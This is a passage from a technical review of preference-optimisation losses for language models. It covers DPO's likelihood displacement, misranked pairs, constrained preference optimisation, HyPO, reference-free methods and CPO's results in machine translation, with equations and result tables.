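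They then compared three remedies. The first was a likelihood term, which increases the preferred answer's rate of change by $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$. They tried three strengths and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The second was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. The third was to replace the models' own answers with "gold" pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, written by various models and labelled by people.

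| Training | Preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Dropped sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose by more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |

The likelihood term reversed the displacement and prevented the harm. Filtering also prevented the harm and raised refusals further, even though the preferred answers still became far less likely. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. Good behaviour therefore does not require the preferred answer to become more likely, and a rise in its probability does not reliably measure how good the behaviour is.

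The comparison does not prove that filtering is the better remedy in general. Five per cent of about 370 pairs is only 18 or 19. At the stated batch size of 32, one epoch on those pairs would be a single update, against about a dozen on the full data, so the filtered models also had far fewer updates in which to drift. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data may be acceptable for a narrow goal such as refusal, but they did not test filtering on general instruction-following, where the discarded pairs might be useful.

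### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does little damage when a prompt has many good answers. If a model becomes less likely to write one particular packing list for a beach holiday, the probability can move to thousands of equally useful lists. Because DPO has improved many chat models, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

The raw log-probabilities can also make the change look larger than it is. An average fall of 0.1 per token makes each token about 10% less likely. Over a typical UltraFeedback answer, this adds up to a fall of about 30, which makes that exact answer some $10^{13}$ times less likely. But the model already had almost no chance of writing that answer word for word, and the style and content of its answers may have hardly changed.

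Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability matters also depends on where the answer came from. If it was just the better of two mediocre attempts by the model, there is no strong reason to make it more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that there is a strong reason when the answer was written by a person as a demonstration, or when it came from a stronger model that a smaller one is supposed to imitate. In both cases the preferred answer is the target, so lowering its probability works against the purpose of the training.

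Making the preferred answer less likely does even more harm in mathematics. Only a few answers to a problem are correct, so almost any probability that a correct solution loses will go to a wrong one. Several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues suggest that catastrophic displacement causes these drops.

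## Why a falling loss can leave the wrong answer ahead

DPO's loss can also fall while the model keeps ranking the rejected answer first, even without likelihood displacement. In the invented pair, the reference model's log-probability gap is −2. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 1, making it 2.7 times as likely as before, and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward gap grows from 0 to 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. But the log-probability gap is still −1, so the rejected answer remains 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

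The loss measures improvement over the reference model, so its value alone doesn't show whether the trained model ranks a pair correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived the threshold in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If the reference model's gap is $-c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The next table applies this at $\beta=0.1$. Its last column gives the factor that scales DPO's gradient; this factor starts at 0.5.

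| Reference model's gap | Loss at which the two answers tie | Gradient factor at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| −10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A gap of −30 is not extreme for answers of several hundred tokens. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 47 for the gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback.

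### How many pairs stay wrongly ranked

Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training on UltraFeedback, the preferred answer had a higher length-normalised log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Even among the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer scored higher on this measure almost half the time.

Chen and colleagues tracked individual pairs while training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness collected by Anthropic, with three runs per model. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had changed to the correct order when the validation loss reached its minimum, where developers would normally stop training. The ranking improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Most of the pairs that the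 trained models ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

The strength of the tie to the reference model makes a large difference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with different values of $\beta$ and measured both rankings on held-out pairs:

| $\beta$ | Pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward | Pairs ranked correctly by log-probability | Length-controlled win rate |
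|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4% |

A smaller $\beta$ puts more pairs in the right order, but the win rate drops at the smallest $\beta$. A second model, Tulu-2-7B, degenerated altogether at that setting.

Length also explains part of the apparent error. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues tested four finished chat models on AlpacaFarm, the preferred answer had the higher total log-probability in 40–42% of pairs and the higher average per token in 53–54%. A model can therefore give a long, good answer a lower total than a short, poor one without having learned to prefer poor answers. Chen and colleagues advise against measuring a model's quality by its ranking accuracy.

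### The argument for a conditional equivalence

Yang and colleagues argue that the problem goes back to DPO's derivation, and that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. Let $\delta_\pi$ be a model's log-probability gap on a pair and $\Delta r^*$ the true difference in reward between the two answers. Their first premise follows from the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective:

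$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}$$

The optimal model therefore starts from the reference model's gap and adds a correction. It ranks the pair correctly only if the correction is large enough, which gives the condition

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}$$

For the invented pair, $\Delta r^*$ must exceed 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means more than 55% of people must favour the preferred answer. At a reference gap of −30, more than 95% must favour it.

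The next premise is that DPO can validly insert the optimal model into the Bradley-Terry formula only if that model ranks the answers as people do. Yang and colleagues conclude that when it does not, RLHF produces a model that favours the rejected answer, while DPO instead trains the model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does.

They call the set of models with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}<\delta_\pi<0$ the undesirable solution space. Such a model has improved on the reference and lowered the loss, but still ranks the pair wrongly. The model with a gap of −1 in the example is in this set. DPO's gradient still increases the gap for such a model, but its effect weakens as the gap approaches zero.

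Yang and colleagues also compare DPO with margin ranking, in which a hinge loss $\max(0,m-\delta_\pi)$ penalises any gap smaller than a required size $m$. As $\beta$ grows, DPO's loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

$$\max(0,\;\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta_\pi)$$

The required gap is therefore the reference model's own gap, which can be negative. For the invented pair, it is −2, so a model with a gap of −1 already meets it.

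The comparison explains why a reference model's mistakes tend to survive, but it overstates how hard they are to correct. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss is far from a hinge. On the invented pair, DPO's gradient factor starts at 0.5 and is still 0.475 when the gap reaches −1. The gradient becomes very weak only if the reference model is badly wrong.

The undesirable space exists whenever the reference gap is negative, even if the condition holds. For example, if 73% of people favoured the preferred answer, $\Delta r^*$ would be 1 and the optimal gap would be 8. The condition would be met, but training could still stop at a gap of −1.

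### Does the fault lie in DPO or in the shared objective?

The substitution in DPO's derivation works for any reference model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives $\Delta r^*=\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only $\Delta r^*$. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix. Chen and colleagues had already proved that perfectly optimised DPO and RLHF arrive at the same ratio between the two answers. If $\alpha$ is the share of people who favour the preferred one, then

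$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that 52.5% of people favour the preferred answer in the invented pair. Then $\Delta r^*$ is 0.1, the condition fails, and the RLHF optimum has a gap of $-2+0.1/0.1=-1$. Now suppose DPO trains on many labels for this pair, 52.5% of them one way and 47.5% the other. With $z$ as the reward gap, its average loss is

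$$-0.525\log\sigma(z)-0.475\log\sigma(-z)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(z)=0.525$, or $z=0.1$, which again means a gap of −1. Both methods therefore leave the rejected answer ahead on a pair that violates the condition.

Yang and colleagues' remaining argument is that the DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so DPO's optimum is infinite while RLHF's is finite. This is true when all the labels for a pair agree, but then it is true of every pair, whether or not it meets the condition. Their proof that the condition is necessary takes a pair that violates it, raises the gap slightly above the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls. The calculation never uses the violation, so it would also apply to a pair that meets the condition. That would contradict the other half of their theorem, which says that the two optima coincide for such a pair.

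The optimum depends on whether the labels record how often people prefer an answer or only which answer won. With one label per pair, as in most datasets, DPO has no finite optimum, however good the reference model is. A separate reward model fitted without constraints to the same labels would have the same problem.

So the RLHF objective itself can favour the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues accept this as the correct trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. They argue that RLHF developers can see the problem and adjust $\beta$ or the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve does not show it. But DPO has the same $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ in the Mistral experiment corrected many rankings. Developers can also detect the wrong order by comparing two log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

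The share of misranking that comes from the shared objective depends on the size of the true reward differences. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. But their average correction $\Delta r^*/\beta$ is only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the preferred answer only about 50.5% of the time. With corrections this small, whether a pair meets the condition depends mostly on whether the reference model already ranks it correctly.

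Chen and colleagues instead inferred the reward differences from how human raters had split their votes. They calculated that, with perfect optimisation, two DPO-trained models, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, would rank 99% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly at the median $\beta$ considered, and at least 90% at the worst $\beta$. Both models actually ranked 42% correctly. The ideal figures are generous, because a unanimous vote implies an infinite reward difference, which Chen and colleagues had to cap, and because the two models had trained on other data. Even so, the large shortfall and the rarity of corrections during training suggest that much of the misranking arises because training ends far from the optimum, and less because the optimum is wrong.

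### Constrained preference optimisation

The loss that Yang and colleagues propose does not depend on their equivalence theorem, and it may help even if the theorem is wrong. Constrained preference optimisation adds $\gamma$ times the average log-probability gap on the training pairs to the RLHF objective, so that the optimum no longer depends only on reward and closeness to the reference. For a single pair, the new optimum satisfies

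$$\Delta r^*=\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The probabilities under the optimal model are unknown, so Yang and colleagues replace them with the reference model's. The result is DPO with a target margin that differs from pair to pair:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\tilde\gamma\big)\big],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

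They prove that with a large enough $\gamma$, the ideal solution ranks every training pair correctly. The least probable answers get the largest margins.

The formula, taken literally, produces absurdly large margins. For the short answers in the invented pair, $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $e^{40}$ and $e^{38}$, so at $\gamma=0.25$ the target margin would be about $7\times10^{16}$. The gradient factor would stay at 1, which turns the loss into the "unlikelihood" loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat a single word. Changing $\gamma$ would then have no effect on training, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments the length-controlled win rate was 26.5% at $\gamma=0.10$ and 34.0% at 0.25. Their code presumably uses probabilities on another scale. If it used the average log-probability per token, for instance, the invented pair's target margin would be about 3.

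The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with pairs chosen by a reward model called ArmoRM:

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard win rate | 90% interval on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.2–30.4 |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% | 27.3–32.3 |
| Constrained preference optimisation | 26.6% | 32.6% | 30.7–35.0 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are small. On Arena-Hard, the interval barely clears DPO's and overlaps with SimPO's.

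A second experiment produced much larger differences. Yang and colleagues degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for constrained preference optimisation. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable space first rose under both losses, then fell quickly under constrained preference optimisation, while many pairs remained just below a gap of zero under DPO.

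This is good evidence that a target margin helps a model recover from a bad reference. However, the spoiled model was also the starting point for training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Yang and colleagues also didn't report whether a smaller $\beta$ would have allowed the model to recover under DPO.

### Ignoring the reference only where it is wrong

A simpler remedy keeps the reference model's gap when it is positive and replaces it with zero when it is negative. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call DPO's early loss of force on wrongly ranked pairs premature satisfaction. Their loss, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term:

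$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\max\{0,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)\big]$$

This amounts to DPO with a target margin of $\beta|\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}|$ on pairs the reference model ranks wrongly and no target margin on the others. At $\beta=0.1$, the margin makes little difference for the invented pair. At a model gap of −1, the gradient factor is 0.525 instead of DPO's 0.475. If the reference gap were −30, the factor would still be 0.525, ten times DPO's 0.052.

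With the same starting model and training settings, HyPO raised the share of correctly ranked evaluation pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and training took about as long as with DPO.

HyPO's main results come from a stronger version that uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and adds a fixed target margin. With Llama-3-8B-Base, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, compared with 24.3% for DPO and 30.7% for SimPO. The comparison with SimPO somewhat favours HyPO, which had the benefit of a finished SimPO run. When Yuan, Yu and colleagues removed both additions, the average score on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 4.2 points, while plain DPO scored 8.9 points below the full version. Clipping the reference therefore accounts for about half of the gain over DPO.

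Yang and colleagues tested the same change as HyPO, clipping negative reference gaps to zero in the DPO loss, as a baseline. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for constrained preference optimisation. They give no score for ordinary DPO in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether clipping helped or hurt. They also derive a variant with a hard constraint on the gap, but did not test it. Although they derived it differently, its loss is algebraically identical to a smoothed version of HyPO.

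Clipping assumes that the label is right whenever the reference model disagrees with it. If the label is wrong, HyPO pushes the model towards the worse answer harder than DPO does. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Better reference models reduce disagreements only slightly. Even their SimPO-trained reference disagreed with the labels on about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs.

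### What a model loses without its reference

CPO and SimPO use no reference model, so their loss depends on the model's own ranking. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. They note that DPO can match that memory use if developers compute the reference model's probabilities separately.

The reference also limits how far training can distort the model. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when DPO loses this limit and gets nothing in its place. They trained the same Mistral-7B model with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\delta_\theta)$ and chose the best $\beta$ for each method:

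| | DPO | Same loss without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly by log-probability | 60.5% | 69.7% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Average answer length | 359 | 745 |

The model without the reference ranked more pairs correctly, but its answers were worse and twice as long. Liu and colleagues traced the length to the token that ends an answer. Without the reference, that token's probability became more extreme in general but differed less between preferred and rejected answers.

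They also proved that this loss corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every possible answer equal probability. Removing the fluent reference model therefore has the same effect as replacing it with a uniform one, which may be why the best $\beta$ was 100 without the reference and 0.01 with it.

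Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. While a model's weights stayed near their starting point, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, so a loss that corrects more rankings can make the model worse at writing.

Methods that succeed without a reference model add some other restraint, such as a likelihood term or length normalisation. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO stayed reasonably close to its starting model, and they attribute this partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They warn that a model not explicitly tied to a reference could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

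A stronger reference model can also help, but it has to suit the model being trained. Liu and colleagues raised their Mistral model's win rate from 16.3% to 20.3% by using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which itself scored 20.6%, as the reference. With the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference, the win rate was only 15.4%. The opposite happened with Tulu-2-7B, which descends from Llama 2. Its win rate rose from its usual 10.5% to 11.2% with the Llama reference but fell to 7.9% with the Mistral reference, below the 8.5% it had scored before any preference training.

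## Contrastive preference optimisation

CPO drops the reference model and uses a likelihood term as its restraint. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed it for machine translation, where plain DPO on the same preference pairs left their model slightly worse than before. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_w\big],\qquad \delta_\theta=\log\pi_w-\log\pi_l$$

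Here $\delta_\theta$ is again the log-probability gap of the model in training. The first term compares the two answers' probabilities directly, and the second is the likelihood term. Xu and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$.

### Flawed references and near-perfect translations

Developers usually train translation models by fine-tuning them on human translations, called references. Xu and colleagues argued that a model trained this way can hardly become better than its references and gets no information about which mistakes to avoid. The lack of this information matters most for strong models, whose errors are small, such as leaving out a detail.

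To check the quality of the references, they took 2,009 sentences per direction from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations, covering translation between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They compared the references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. They scored both with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two large neural networks that estimate translation quality without needing a reference.

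For translations into English, ALMA averaged 88.33 on KIWI-XXL, against 85.31 for the references, and scored higher on 73% of the sentences. For translations from English, the references had the better average, but ALMA scored higher on 42% of the sentences. ALMA had seen some FLORES-200 sentences in its earlier training, which may have raised its scores. In one example, the human translator wrote "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while both models spelled out the abbreviation, which stands for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council.

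The preference pairs came from the same three sources. For each sentence, Xu and colleagues averaged the two metrics' scores, labelled the highest-scoring of the three translations as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the middle one. The rejected translation was therefore often good. This procedure produced about 20,000 pairs. Adding about 2,000 pairs labelled by people made almost no difference to the results.

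Preference pairs of two competent translations of the same sentence are prone to likelihood displacement. The translations share most of their meaning and many of their words, so their gradients are likely to be similar.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the DPO loss and removes the reference model to save memory and computing time. In its place, Xu and colleagues put a uniform distribution $U$, whose log-probability gap is zero on every pair. This leaves

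$$\mathcal L(\pi_\theta;U)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\beta\delta_\theta)\big]$$

This is the same loss that doubled the length of answers and lowered the win rate in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

To justify the substitution, Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about a different reference, an ideal model $\pi_w$ that matches the distribution of preferred answers exactly. They show that

$$\mathcal L(\pi_\theta;\pi_w)+C\le\mathcal L(\pi_\theta;U),\qquad C=\mathbb E\big[\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

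The constant $C$ does not depend on the model being trained, so reducing the right-hand side reduces an upper bound on the DPO loss with the ideal reference.

The proof assumes $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$. For one pair, let $a=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)^\beta$, $b=\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^\beta$ and $p=\pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta$. The DPO loss is $-\log\frac{ap}{ap+b}$, and adding $\log p$ gives $-\log\frac{a}{ap+b}$. Since $p$ is at most 1, the denominator is at most $a+b$, so the expression is at most $-\log\frac{a}{a+b}$, which is the loss with the uniform reference.

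The likelihood term comes from a constraint. Xu and colleagues require the trained model to stay close to the preferred data:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w(y_w\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\big]<\epsilon$$

They call this a behaviour-cloning regulariser because behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate recorded behaviour. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty added to the loss. With $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ again, the penalty reduces to $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. They set $\lambda$ to 1 instead of deriving it from a chosen $\epsilon$.

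CPO's penalty averages over the preferred answers in the data. It discourages the model from giving those answers low probability and affects other text only indirectly. The KL penalty behind DPO instead averages over the model's own answers and discourages any text that the reference model would be unlikely to produce.

### What the theorem assumes

The ideal model in the proof always writes the preferred answer, so it gives the rejected answer a probability of zero. Then $C$ is $\beta\log 0$, or minus infinity, while the DPO loss with this model as the reference is plus infinity. Their sum is undefined, so the inequality is meaningless.

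If the rejected answer's probability instead approaches zero, the left-hand side approaches $-\beta\delta_\theta$. This is a scaled version of the "unlikelihood" loss under which Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerated, so being an upper bound on it is not a reason to use a loss.

A weaker assumption rescues the inequality. For any reference model with a gap of $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on a pair,

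$$\mathcal L(\pi_\theta;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\big(e^{-\beta\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}}+e^{-\beta\delta_\theta}\big)$$

This is at most $\log(1+e^{-\beta\delta_\theta})$, the loss with the uniform reference, exactly when $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\ge0$. So the bound holds with a finite constant for every reference that ranks the pair correctly or gives a tie, not only for an ideal one.

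But ordinary reference models rank many pairs wrongly, and the inequality reverses on those pairs, including the invented one, where $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-2$. For Liu and colleagues' Mistral model before DPO, the bound would fail on most held-out pairs.

An upper bound can be a poor approximation even where it holds. Suppose a good reference had a gap of 30 on the invented pair and the model in training had reached 15. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient factor would be 0.82 with that reference and 0.18 with the uniform one, so the gradient would be more than four times as large with the good reference. The theorem therefore does not establish that CPO approximates DPO as developers use it, and the case for CPO must rest on experiments.

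### Summed and averaged likelihood terms

Whether CPO prevents displacement depends on how its likelihood term is scaled. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, but training code often divides this sum by the number of tokens.

In the invented pair, training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −38 to −60. The contrastive term of CPO falls from 0.80 to 0.20. The preferred answer has 20 tokens, so the two versions of the likelihood term give different totals:

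| | Before training | After training | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive term | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Likelihood term, summed | 40.00 | 45.00 | |
| **Total with the sum** | **40.80** | **45.20** | **+4.40** |
| Likelihood term, averaged per token | 2.00 | 2.25 | |
| **Total with the average** | **2.80** | **2.45** | **−0.35** |

The displacement that lowered DPO's loss raises CPO's total loss with the sum, but still lowers it with the average.

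The contrastive term cannot go below zero, so it can fall by at most 0.80 on this pair. With the sum, the total loss can therefore fall only if the likelihood term rises by less than 0.80, which makes the preferred answer at most 2.2 times less likely. With the average, the answer's log-probability could drop by almost 16, making it more than 8 million times less likely, before the total had to rise. Likewise, if training with the sum lowers the total loss over a whole dataset, the preferred answers' average log-probability cannot have fallen by as much as the initial average of the contrastive term.

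Xu and colleagues' derivation sums the likelihood term over tokens, but many developers get CPO from TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Its documentation, *CPO Trainer*, gives defaults of 0.1 for $\beta$ and 1.0 for the weight of the likelihood term, as in the original work. It describes the logged likelihood loss as a "mean" without specifying whether the mean is over answers or tokens. PyTorch's cross-entropy function, the usual tool for computing this term, averages over tokens by default, so the averaged form is probably more common in practice. TRL's function for the log-probabilities in the contrastive term sums over tokens by default, which would put the two terms on different scales.

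This is worth checking before copying $\lambda=1$ from one implementation to another. According to Hugging Face's *Examples*, CPO is in the library's experimental module in version 1.9.0.

### When CPO comes close to plain fine-tuning

The weights on the two answers show how much of CPO is fine-tuning. For the summed form, the ratio of the push on the preferred answer to the push on the rejected one is

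$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\delta_\theta)}$$

In the averaged form, $\lambda/|y_w|$ replaces $\lambda$. The next table gives the ratio at the default settings for the 20-token answer in the invented pair and for an answer of 305 tokens, the average length in UltraFeedback.

| Model's log-probability gap | Summed, any length | Averaged, 20 tokens | Averaged, 305 tokens |
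|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 21 | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| 30 | 212 | 11.5 | 1.7 |

In the summed form, the ratio is never below 11, because $\sigma$ is never above 1. The push down on the rejected answer is at most a tenth as strong as the likelihood term and fades as the gap grows, so CPO is almost the same as fine-tuning on pairs that the model already ranks clearly. In the averaged form, the likelihood term nearly vanishes for an answer as long as 305 tokens, and what remains is close to the contrastive loss without a reference that failed for Liu and colleagues.

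A high ratio keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely, but it can also make the rejected answer more likely. For the earlier gradients, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, both answers move in the intended directions only at ratios between 1.25 and 1.8. Summed CPO has a ratio of 19 at the start of training on the invented pair. To first order, the preferred answer's log-probability then rises by $3.9\eta$ and the rejected answer's by $4.8\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the gap between them narrows.

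DPO cannot narrow the gap on a pair in this way, but CPO can whenever the inner product exceeds the preferred answer's squared norm. DPO lowers the preferred answer's probability under the same condition. In this example, the gap shrinks at any ratio above 4. The averaged form starts at 1.9, just above the usable range, so the preferred answer's probability rises and the rejected one's barely moves.

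Yuan and colleagues observed the protective effect in training. On the Reddit summaries, DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both answers, while CPO consistently raised that of the preferred one. The two log-probabilities still tended to move together, so the likelihood term had changed the direction of the movement without removing the entanglement.

### Results in translation

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA for one epoch on the 22,000 pairs, updating only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model. They called the result ALMA-13B-R. For comparison, they separately trained the same starting model with DPO and with fine-tuning on the preferred translations. The test sentences came from the 2021 and 2022 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition. The table gives averages over five languages in each direction.

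| Model | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

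CPO improved on the starting model in every column. It scored above GPT-4 when translating from English and slightly below it when translating into English. DPO lowered every score a little.

Xu and colleagues judged the size of the gains using published estimates of how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. A difference of 1.24 points on either metric corresponds to 80% agreement. CPO's gain over the starting model exceeds this in three of the four columns. The exception is KIWI-XXL into English, where the gain is 0.93 points.

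The pattern held for a smaller model and for newer test data. CPO raised the 7-billion-parameter ALMA's KIWI-XXL score from 80.80 to 83.34 for translation from English, and from 80.50 to 81.39 for translation into English. On six directions from WMT 2023, the larger model's average rose from 76.00 to 78.97, above the competition winners' 77.72.

Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the default from the original DPO experiments. DPO might have done better in their comparison with a different value.

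### Which part of the loss helped

CPO adds a likelihood term to DPO and replaces the reference model with a uniform one. In an experiment in Xu and colleagues' appendix, most of the improvement over DPO came from the likelihood term. For translation from English, adding this term while keeping the reference model raised DPO's KIWI-XXL score by 2.67 points, and switching to the uniform reference raised it by another 1.00. For translation into English, the gains were 1.06 and 0.01.

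This undercuts the emphasis of the derivation. The theorem defends the uniform reference, which mattered less, while the likelihood term enters as a regulariser.

The likelihood term was not enough by itself, however. Using it alone amounts to fine-tuning on the preferred translations, which slightly lowered scores for translation from English. DPO alone lowered them too, but CPO, which combines the likelihood term with a contrastive term, raised KIWI-XXL by 2.08 points over the starting model. Contrasting the translations helped only when training also kept the preferred one probable. For translation into English, fine-tuning accounts for about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of its gain on XCOMET. Xu and colleagues also trained with CPO's contrastive term alone, and the scores were again lower than with both terms.

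Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, where they trained a different translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, on a different set of 18,000 pairs. On COMET, a related metric that uses references, DPO with a likelihood term scored 84.99 for translation from English and 83.16 for translation into English, while CPO scored 85.05 and 83.14. Plain DPO made both the preferred and the rejected translations less likely during training and did not improve COMET significantly. Fine-tuning the model before running DPO also worked, with scores of 84.85 from English and 83.18 into English, so imitation can help before preference training as well as during it.

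The choice of rejected translations also mattered. In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced each rejected translation with a damaged copy of the preferred one, deleting words with probability 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with probability 0.3.

| Rejected translations | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
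| Natural | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

For translation from English, using the damaged copies as rejected translations removed most of the gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from rejected translations that are good but imperfect.

This may be because a competent model already gives a scrambled sentence a far lower probability than an intact one. If the gap is 50, the weight on the rejected answer is 0.0007, and CPO reduces almost entirely to its likelihood term. The scores are close to those for plain fine-tuning in both directions, which fits this explanation, but Xu and colleagues did not report the gaps, so it remains a conjecture.

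Removing ALMA's own translations from the candidates also made translation from English worse, and removing GPT-4's made translation into English worse.

### Choosing pairs and judging results with the same metrics

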